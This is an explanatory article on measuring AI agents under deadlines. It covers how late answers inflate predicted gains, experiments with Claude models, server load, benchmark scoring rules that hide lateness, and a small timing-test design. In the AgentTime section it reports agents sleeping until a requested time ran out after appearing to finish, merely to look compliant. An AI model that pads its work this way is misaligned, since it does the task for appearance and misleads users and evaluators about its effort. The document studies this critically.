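The size of the error follows from a little algebra. Suppose every answer is valid and a share p arrives in time. The on-time answers have an average gain of v_on and the late ones v_late. Then

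average gain of all answers = p × v_on + (1 − p) × v_late

predicted gain = p × [p × v_on + (1 − p) × v_late]

delivered gain = p × v_on

and subtracting the delivered gain from the predicted gain leaves

error = p × (1 − p) × (v_late − v_on)

In the paper's example, the average gain of all answers is 0.2 and half of them arrive in time, so the predicted gain is 0.1. But the on-time answers have an average gain of 0.05 and the late ones 0.35. The delivered gain is only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. The error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.075, which is the difference between the two. (If only some answers are valid, the error is also multiplied by the share that are.)

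The error disappears if all the answers are on time or all are late. It is largest when about half arrive in time and the model is slowest on the cases where its help matters most. Something similar could easily happen with travel plans, since an agent may quickly plan a simple trip that the traveler could have planned alone and take hours on a difficult one.

### The replay of 1,200 decisions

To measure the error, Barazandeh and colleagues created synthetic decisions about whether to accept samples of optical fiber and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles). The model received one, three or five noisy measurements of a sample. Accepting a good sample was worth 1, accepting a bad one was worth −1 and rejecting was worth almost exactly 0. The researchers had specified the whole process, so they could calculate the expected value of each choice.

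The tests mainly used Claude Haiku 5.5, which can either answer directly ("fast mode") or reason first ("thinking mode"). Ignoring the time Haiku took to answer, thinking reduced the average loss compared with the best choice from 0.268 to 0.057 over 1,200 decisions. Much of the improvement came from recognizing how little time was left. In fast mode, Haiku often chose to keep working on a good sample when it should have accepted the sample because there was no time for more work before the cutoff.

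A short deadline removed nearly all of thinking's advantage over fast mode. On 600 other decisions, where the only choices were to accept or reject, thinking was worth 0.123 more per decision than fast mode when 60 seconds were allowed, but only 0.005 more when 2.1 seconds were allowed. However, the researchers requested new answers for each deadline, so the answers themselves might have changed.

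For the main experiment, they therefore kept the answers fixed. They collected one answer in each mode for 1,200 new decisions, using a prompt that allowed 60 seconds. Then they replayed the recorded arrival times against a deadline of 2.1 seconds and replaced every late answer with a rejection:

| | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96.25% | 45.25% |
| Average gain of on-time answers | 0.0504 | 0.0509 |
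| Average gain of late answers | 0.0444 | 0.2511 |
| Average gain of all answers | 0.0501 | 0.1605 |
| Predicted gain (on-time rate × average gain) | 0.0482 | 0.0726 |
| Delivered gain | 0.0485 | 0.0230 |

Thinking mode was predicted to do much better than fast mode, but it delivered less than half as much. Its late answers were worth about five times as much as its on-time ones and contained most of the reasoning. Haiku sets its own amount of reasoning in thinking mode, and 96.1% of the on-time answers involved none. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning had an average gain of 0.526, but none arrived within 2.1 seconds. The reasoning may not be what made these answers more valuable, because the researchers couldn't separate its effect from the effect of how difficult the decisions were.

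Part of the error could arise because some kinds of decision are both slower and more valuable than others. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the calculation within 12 groups of similar decisions and averaged the results. The prediction for thinking fell to 0.0470, still twice the delivered gain. Predicting from separate averages overstated thinking's advantage over fast mode by 0.0241 per decision (95% confidence interval 0.0165 to 0.0317).

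They then repeated the replay on 300 new decisions. The overestimate appeared again, at 0.0191 (0.0039 to 0.0341), but the two modes changed order. Thinking now delivered 0.025 more than fast mode, with an interval that included zero. The evidence for the overestimate is therefore fairly strong, but it is still unclear which mode is better at 2.1 seconds.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, the researchers detected no improvement from thinking when they ignored time, and no change in thinking's advantage between 2.1 and 60 seconds. Sonnet's fast mode already made good decisions, with an average loss of 0.062 compared with 0.047 for thinking, so thinking had little room to improve the results. However, the confidence intervals allow for differences of a few hundredths, so the two modes may not be equivalent.

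The choice of fallback also affects the error. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if the software accepted the sample whenever an answer was late, separate averages *understated* thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds. At 2.1 seconds, the original run and the repeat disagreed. The researchers had not planned this check, but the result makes sense, because a late "reject" is worth a great deal if the software would otherwise accept a bad sample.

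A wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. In a comparison of six setups built on four Claude models, researchers used two estimation methods to choose a setup for each of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value. The two methods led to different net values in only 4 cases, and none of those differences was clear. The deadline mattered much more. Claude Opus 5.5 in its standard thinking setup had an average gain of 0.454 when all its answers counted, but only 0.047 when they had to arrive within 2.1 seconds. Sonnet in fast mode gained 0.284 under the same deadline. For deadlines of 4 seconds or more, a more expensive, accelerated version of Opus was best.

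These were all single decisions with a known best answer, and they could have been made by exact calculation, without a language model. The main replay used one fixed fallback and one provider's model. The prompt didn't mention the 2.1-second deadline, although a later check that included the actual deadline found only small changes. The algebra applies to any agent with a deadline, but the size and direction of the error have to be measured for each job. For example, if a planning agent takes longest on requests it eventually gets wrong, its late answers would be worth less than its punctual ones.

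### Waiting and server load

An agent's answer can be late even if the agent works quickly. In one experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues started the clock when a measurement became available, before they sent the request to the model. Preparing the request and spacing out successive calls took a median of 4.6 seconds. At least 96.5% of answers in both modes missed the 2.1-second deadline, mostly because of this delay. For the trip to India, the clock should likewise start when the traveler sends the request, even if the agent then waits in a queue.

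Other users can slow an agent down too. The researchers ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor and sent it bursts of either 8 or 56 simultaneous requests, each due within 45 seconds. Of the thinking-mode answers they scored, 79.2% were valid and on time with 8 requests, compared with 1.4% (1 of 72) with 56.

Someone watching only the server's total output would have thought it was doing better, because it rose from 140 to 438 tokens per second. But each thinking answer was coming out at about half the speed. If an answer's first token arrives after t₀ seconds and the rest follow at r tokens per second, an answer of n tokens meets a deadline of s seconds only if

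n ≤ r × (s − t₀)

With 8 requests, the average speed was 35.8 tokens per second and the first token arrived after about 2 seconds, which left time for roughly 1,500 tokens. With 56 requests, the speed was 17.4 tokens per second and the first token took 10 seconds, which left time for about 600 tokens, but the median thinking answer at that load used about 1,260. Fast answers were only seven tokens long, and all arrived in time at both loads.

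Simultaneous bursts are harsher than ordinary traffic, in which requests arrive at different times, so the fall to 1.4% is a poor forecast for a real service. But an evaluator who tests an agent on an idle server and deploys it on a busy one could still overestimate how well the agent will perform.

### Partial credit for late work

Some benchmarks combine success and speed into one score. Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *AgentSLABench*, published in August, multiply an agent's success by a factor for each resource it uses:

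score = success × min(1, allowed time / actual time) × min(1, allowed cost / actual cost) × min(1, allowed memory / actual memory)

A run that stays within every limit keeps its full score. If a successful run takes 80 minutes when the limit was 60, its score is 60/80 = 0.75. A grant proposal finished 20 minutes after the funder stopped accepting applications would get that same score, even though it could no longer be submitted.

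The paper contradicts itself on this point. It also states that any run over budget scores zero, and describes software that stops a run at the time limit and records a failure. With that cutoff, the 80-minute run would score zero and the time factor would never matter. The published results don't show which rule applies, because all the specialized agents stayed within their limits.

The formula could suit a soft deadline if a result that takes twice the allowed time is worth half as much. For a firm deadline, the factor should fall to zero as soon as the deadline passes. For a hard deadline, a late result should get a negative score, because with a score of zero a car crash would count as no worse than an unfinished report.

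A firm deadline can also change which agent is better. Suppose one agent always succeeds but takes 80 minutes, while another takes 50 minutes and succeeds in 70% of runs. With 60 minutes allowed, the formula gives the slow agent 0.75 and the fast one 0.70. But if the task is to submit a grant proposal within those 60 minutes, the slow agent always misses the deadline, so the fast agent is better.

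Even for soft deadlines, dividing the allowed time by the actual time penalizes the same delay less when the agent had longer to work. An answer that is 20 minutes late scores 0.75 if the agent had an hour, but 0.993 if it had two days, although the user waits an extra 20 minutes in both cases. It is better to base the score on the arrival time and to agree with the user on how quickly the answer loses value. The weekly report, for instance, could score 1 until 9:00 on Monday and then fall evenly to 0 when the next report is due a week later. A report that arrived at 9:00 on Tuesday would score 6/7, or about 0.86.

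### Scoring what is in force at the deadline

For a firm deadline, the evaluator can avoid these problems by scoring the situation at the moment the deadline passes:

1. Write down the deadline as a time on the clock, with its time zone, and say where the answer has to arrive. For the trip to India, the traveler must have the plan by 17:00 on Friday, San Francisco time.
2. Write down the fallback action and its value. Here, the traveler buys nothing and lets the held fare expire.
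3. At the deadline, save the latest plan the traveler has received and a record of any bookings.
4. Test that plan and those bookings against the table of conditions. If there is no plan and no booking, score the fallback.
5. Subtract the fallback's value from the result to find out what the agent added.

The evaluator should choose the fallback before seeing any results, because the choice can change which agent looks better. The traveler might instead buy the held fare at 16:59 if no plan has arrived. A plan delivered at 17:20 could then still be useful, but the traveler would risk having bought a ticket for a trip they can't afford.

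If the agent delivers a valid plan at 15:00 and a better one at 17:20, the evaluator scores the first. If the agent replaces a valid plan with a $5,280 one at 16:50, the evaluator scores the replacement, and the agent fails. An agent that buys the flight at 16:55 but never finds affordable rooms should get a negative score, because it has left the traveler worse off than the fallback would have.

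This rule rewards an agent for sending a usable plan early and improving it while there is time. Barazandeh and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, requesting both a fast answer and a thinking answer for each decision. They used the thinking answer if it arrived in time, the fast answer if it didn't, and the fallback if both were late or invalid. On recorded answers, this delivered slightly more than the better single mode (0.0077 per decision, averaged over five deadlines) but cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive. For a trip worth thousands of dollars, even a small improvement could justify paying for a second run.

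Suppose an evaluator gives 20 travel requests to a quick agent and a slow one. A valid plan is worth 1 and the fallback 0. The quick agent meets every deadline, and 6 of its plans are valid. The slow agent produces 12 valid plans, but 8 of them miss their deadlines, while all its invalid plans are on time. Only 4 of the slow agent's plans are therefore usable, so the quick agent is the better choice. Multiplying the slow agent's on-time rate of 60% by its success rate of 60% would wrongly favor it, because the result is 36%, or about 7 usable plans. The evaluator should still record the 8 late plans, because they show that the slow agent could deliver twice as many usable plans as the quick one if users started it early enough.

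## Measuring whether agents can keep to a time limit

A language model has no clock, and the text it receives doesn't change just because time has passed. If the traveler answers a question after two days instead of ten seconds, the model gets the same words. It can't measure how fast it generates text either, since that depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using it. An agent that has to deliver a plan by 17:00 must therefore work out the time from clues in its input or look it up with a tool.

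### What an agent can infer time from

Most trajectories contain plenty of clues to how long the run took. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found some in every log they examined, such as file dates, timestamps in build logs and test programs that print how long they took. Trajectory length is another clue. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events correlated with running time at 0.91 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.52 in OpenAI's Codex.

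To find out how much agents depend on these clues, the researchers asked three agents how long their own finished runs had taken, using 23 tasks. With a tool that gave the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Removing every tool made little difference, because the timestamps were still in the trajectory. When the researchers removed the timestamps too, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. (Guessing 5 or 20 minutes for a 10-minute run is an error of a factor of 2.) GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were off by a factor of about 2.6. Much of the error came from short science questions, and without those the factors were between 1.4 and 2.0.

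Agents can thus read the time from their surroundings fairly well when someone asks them to. Using it unprompted is harder.

### Agents that ignore how old their information is

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice that information has gone stale. The researchers built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from published regulations, which hardly change, to stock prices. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that depends on it. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the question. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear verdict.

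A model's score is the average of how often it looked again when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they preferred that. A model that always looks again gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just above 55%, as expected when nothing showed how long the gap was. Even with a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models made more tool calls when they had timestamps, including calls that people considered unnecessary. They also made more calls in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may have been using the number of turns to estimate roughly how much time had passed.

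Stating the length of the gap outright helped little, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. The researchers could read the Qwen3 models' reasoning, which cited a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models. Extra training produced large gains in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

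All these models are old, and newer ones may do better. To test a newer model on the trip to India, an evaluator can let the agent find a fare, move the timestamps forward two days, raise the price in the airline's test data and then ask the agent to book. An agent that relies on the old price could exceed the $5,000 limit even if its arithmetic is correct.

A clock tool has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the agent checks it and acts on the result. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a timer while they answered mathematics and science questions. They measured how long each model normally took, allowed it 0.75, 1, 2 or 3 times as long, and marked late answers wrong. At the shortest limit, GPT-5.1 answered 33–48% of questions in time, depending on the test. In two of the three tests, it checked the timer on only 8% of questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked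 it on every question, but answered only 33% and 43% in time in two tests, and 75% in the third. A small model the researchers trained to work with a timer was on time more often than the similar Qwen3-8B in all three tests.

### A deadline stated once, and updates on the time left

A simpler approach is for the harness to tell the agent how much time is left. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested this with simulated negotiations. Two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a job candidate who have to agree on a salary, start date and other terms within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message uses up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words per minute. An average message of 93 words takes 37 seconds, so the shortest negotiation has room for about six messages.

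In one condition, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, each message also gave the number of seconds left. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each limit and condition with GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model then behind ChatGPT. The agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) without updates and in 97 of 300 (32%) with them. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents were much more likely to accept them when they got updates.

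The agents could negotiate, since 98–100% of negotiations ended in a deal when the researchers replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages. They also had the speaking rate and the whole conversation, so they could have estimated the elapsed time by counting words.

It is less clear that a lack of time information was the main problem. A note on every message urging the agents to hurry, without any numbers, produced even more deals than the countdown. In follow-up tests, the researchers repeated the original limit with every message, or told the agents to estimate the time left themselves. The figures are the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, and each test had its own comparison runs:

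| Model | Test 1: limit stated once | Limit repeated | Time left given | Test 2: limit stated once | Agent told to track time | Time left given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Only a countdown helped all three models. Telling the agent to track time worked better than the countdown for one model but slightly worsened another's results.

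Updates clearly raised the number of deals in only five of the ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal in either condition, so its results are weak evidence of how well it tracks time. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and sent only about 2.5 messages per negotiation. In a second, harder scenario, updates raised the share of deals from zero to at most 5%. Sehgal and colleagues did not test human participants, who might have missed many of these deadlines too.

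An evaluator should give the agent the same time information it will have in use, and record what that information was. Before changing the model, a developer whose agent misses deadlines can try giving the agent a countdown.

### AgentTime

The agents in those studies had seconds or minutes to work. AgentTime covers much longer work, with 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks in programming, computer use, web research and other fields. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave each agent every task three times, with a different requested duration each time. Each duration was usually four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest was 60 hours.

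They added an instruction to "work on this task for a full" number of minutes or hours and complete it as well as possible in that time. A program outside the agent's container timed each run from when it delivered the task to when the agent's session ended. The agent could check the time from inside the container, but it couldn't see or change the recorded running time. Runs could continue past the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended them at twice the longest time requested for that task. The 41 runs that reached the cutoff stayed in the results.

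A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the request:

| Agent | Runs | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Change in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 666 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 666 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 659 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

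Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after using about 30% of the requested time. It followed the requested time much better on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve.

Astra and Sol ran in Codex and Fable in Claude Code, so the harness could have caused some of the difference. To check, the researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks. On the same 98 runs, Astra's on-time share fell from 61% in Codex to 27% in Claude Code, and Fable's from 5% in Claude Code to 1% in Codex. In both harnesses, Astra still adjusted its running time to the request far more than Fable did, so the model explains most of the gap. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may have caused part of Astra's decline.

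Judging from the trajectories, Fable seems to have overrun partly because it often did most of its thinking before it checked the clock, and then counted the requested time from that first check. When asked in Codex to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

Agents that ended on time didn't always work until then. In the 158 Astra runs with trajectories clear enough to classify, the agent explicitly slept in 14 after appearing to finish, and rechecked earlier work in 74. Sleeping was more common in runs that ended on time and involved more than answering a question, occurring in 14 of 49 for Astra and 3 of 13 for Sol. Rechecking may be useful, but sleeping until the time is up only makes the agent appear to follow the instruction.

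Extra time usually didn't improve the result. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same at both for nearly two thirds of the tasks and higher at the longest for only about a quarter.

The researchers also asked each agent to forecast how long a task would take, then compared the forecast with the time it took in a separate run with no time request. Sol's forecasts were too high for 83% of tasks, Astra's for 66% and Fable's for 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median running time was 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. Although Astra was the best at keeping to a requested time, its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. An agent that can keep to a time limit may therefore still misjudge how long a task will take.

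### Working for an hour and finishing within an hour

A request to work for a full hour is different from a request to finish within an hour. An agent that produces a good plan in 12 minutes and stops has finished within the hour but has not worked for the full hour. An agent that stops at 61 minutes has come close enough to working for an hour, but it has missed the deadline if the one-hour limit was firm.

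An agent can finish close to a requested time and still miss it as a deadline. AgentTime's published times cover 18 of its exam questions, and each agent answered every one under three time requests, for 54 runs per agent. All 54 of Astra's runs in Codex ended after the requested time, often by only 1–4%, so Astra would have missed every one if the requested times had been deadlines. Fable, the worst of the three agents at following the request, would have met 31 of 54.

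This doesn't mean that Fable is better at meeting deadlines, because AgentTime did not test them. Astra's instruction was to work for the full period, and it might well have stopped sooner if asked to answer by a certain time. AgentTime does show that Astra can regulate its running time, which should help with deadlines, and that Fable often doesn't when asked to.

The shortest requests in the study are the closest to a tight deadline, because some left too little time for the task. Astra ran more than 5% over the requested time on 75% of them, Fable on 79% and Sol on 91%. So an agent may keep working past its time when the task isn't finished, which would be a problem for the traveler, whose deadline is Friday at 17:00. The study used one wording of the instruction and ran each task once per requested time, so its averages are more reliable than its result for any single task.

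### How benchmarks hide lateness

Many benchmarks can't show that an agent is late because their simulated world pauses while the model thinks. According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most benchmarks for web agents, customer support and coding work this way. *AutoPILOT* (2026) describes AFK-Bench, a set of games that agents can play under two clocks. The game either pauses while the model works on a response, which gives the agent unlimited time to think, or keeps running.

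Results can change greatly depending on whether the clock is paused or running. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 web and game tasks, such as winning a live auction without bidding over $3,600. With the clock paused, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks at high reasoning effort. With the clock running, Claude completed 14% and Gemini 24%. When the researchers counted the same time per token for every model, to remove differences in server speed, the figures were 30% and 34%, so slow servers explain only part of the drop. Seconds matter in these tasks, but pausing the clock would matter much less for an agent that has all afternoon to plan a trip.

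A benchmark can count an agent's thinking time without penalizing it for outages. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) counts the time a model spends writing as time passing in a simulated smartphone. To exclude delays from outages and request limits, it pauses the simulation while the model responds, then moves the clock forward by the time the response should have taken. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed the time-sensitive tasks.

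Other benchmarks remove the time limit or make it too long to matter. AgentTime had to remove the original time limits from its 18 benchmarks so that those limits wouldn't determine how long agents worked. Its task scores therefore don't show how the agents would have done under them. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks, gives every task the same eight-hour limit, which leading models "never or rarely" reach, according to its announcement.

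The maintainers raised the limits to reduce noise, and there is a good argument for doing so. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the failed runs on an earlier version, 2.1, had run out of time. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in a harness called Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the limits were up to 32 times as long, so Terminus-2 was slower but could solve nearly as many tasks. Long limits are useful to a developer who wants to know what an agent can eventually do, but a user with a deadline needs to know how it scores at the short ones. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2025) had ruled that a submission with altered limits wasn't comparable with the others, because time limits affect how hard a task is.

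Dropping late runs from the average hides lateness more directly. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday requests, including travel planning, and allows 50 minutes per turn. If a timeout or crash interrupts an attempt, the benchmark excludes that attempt and retries until one run finishes cleanly. The best pass rate, 54.55%, therefore describes only runs that finished. A user whose agent timed out twice before succeeding would have waited through all three attempts.

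*Accelerate Bench* (2026) has a better rule, scoring a timeout as the agent's failure and replacing only runs that failed for outside reasons. The replaced runs included 215 in which the model provider's service kept failing. Excluding them is fair to the model, but each of those failures would still have hurt a traveler with a deadline.

Finally, a benchmark can report running time in a separate column. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests the analysis of biological data, lists average duration and cost as measures of efficiency. According to its documentation, a run fails if it crashes or exceeds 100 steps, but a slow run with few steps could still pass. Someone who needs an answer within an hour can't tell from accuracy and average duration how many correct answers would arrive in time. Barazandeh and colleagues demonstrated the reason with late answers in automated laboratories.

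### A timing test with 20 runs

AgentTime cost about $93,000 in model use and rented hardware, but an evaluator can learn a lot about one agent from a much smaller test. Suppose the traveler's agent usually takes about 40 minutes to plan a trip without a limit. The evaluator chooses five travel requests and four deadlines of 20, 40, 80 and 160 minutes. The 20-minute deadline is too short for the agent to work as usual, so it will show whether the agent can send a simpler plan or warn the user in time.

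Every request gets every deadline, in a fresh session, for 20 runs in total. If the evaluator gave the harder requests longer deadlines, it would be impossible to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the request. The procedure for each run is:

1. State the deadline as a clock time and say that a later plan will be useless. Give the agent the current time, a clock tool or updates only if it will have them in real use.
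2. Start a timer outside the agent's control when the request is delivered. Time spent in a queue counts.
3. At the deadline, have a separate program copy whatever the user has received. The agent must not be able to change this copy.
4. Test the copy against the table of conditions. If nothing has arrived, the run fails.
5. Let the agent continue in a test environment, with no real bookings or payments, and record when it finishes and whether that plan is valid. This doesn't change the score.
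6. Keep all 20 runs in the denominator.

Evaluators can repeat a run with the same request and deadline if their own equipment breaks. The inclusion rules of *Async-RBench* (2026) are a good example because they require a documented fault for any rerun and forbid picking the best of several valid attempts. If the test measures whether the user gets a plan in time, an outage at the model provider should count as a failure.

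Scoring the files that exist at the deadline may reward agents that save their work as they go. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) stops each run after five hours and scores the files in its output folder. Runs that reached the limit scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for the rest. In the Codex harness, runs that reached the limit scored 35.1, close to the 36.8 for its other runs, while in five other harnesses they scored zero. Few runs reached the limit, and they involved different tasks, so the harness may not be the cause of the difference.

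The 20 runs might turn out like this:

| Deadline | Valid plan at the deadline | Invalid plan at the deadline | Nothing yet, but a valid plan later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 40 minutes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 80 minutes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 160 minutes | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **4** | **6** |

The agent had a valid plan in place in 10 of 20 runs (50%). Dropping the six late runs would have raised the result to 10 of 14 (71%). Setting no deadline, or stopping the clock while the model was thinking, would have raised it to 16 of 20 (80%).

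The total depends on which deadlines the evaluator chose, so the results for each deadline are more useful. They range from one in five at 20 minutes to four in five at 160 minutes. Even a 40-minute deadline, which matches the agent's usual running time, is too risky for the traveler, who needs the plan by 16:40 on Friday to have 20 minutes to read it. Based on these figures, the traveler should start the agent by 14:00 to allow 160 minutes.

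With only five runs per deadline, four successes give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99% for the true success rate. To find out whether a countdown helps, an evaluator would need many more requests, each run with and without it. One of the five plans was invalid even with 160 minutes, so more time wouldn't fix every failure. The evaluator should look for the cause in that plan's trajectory.
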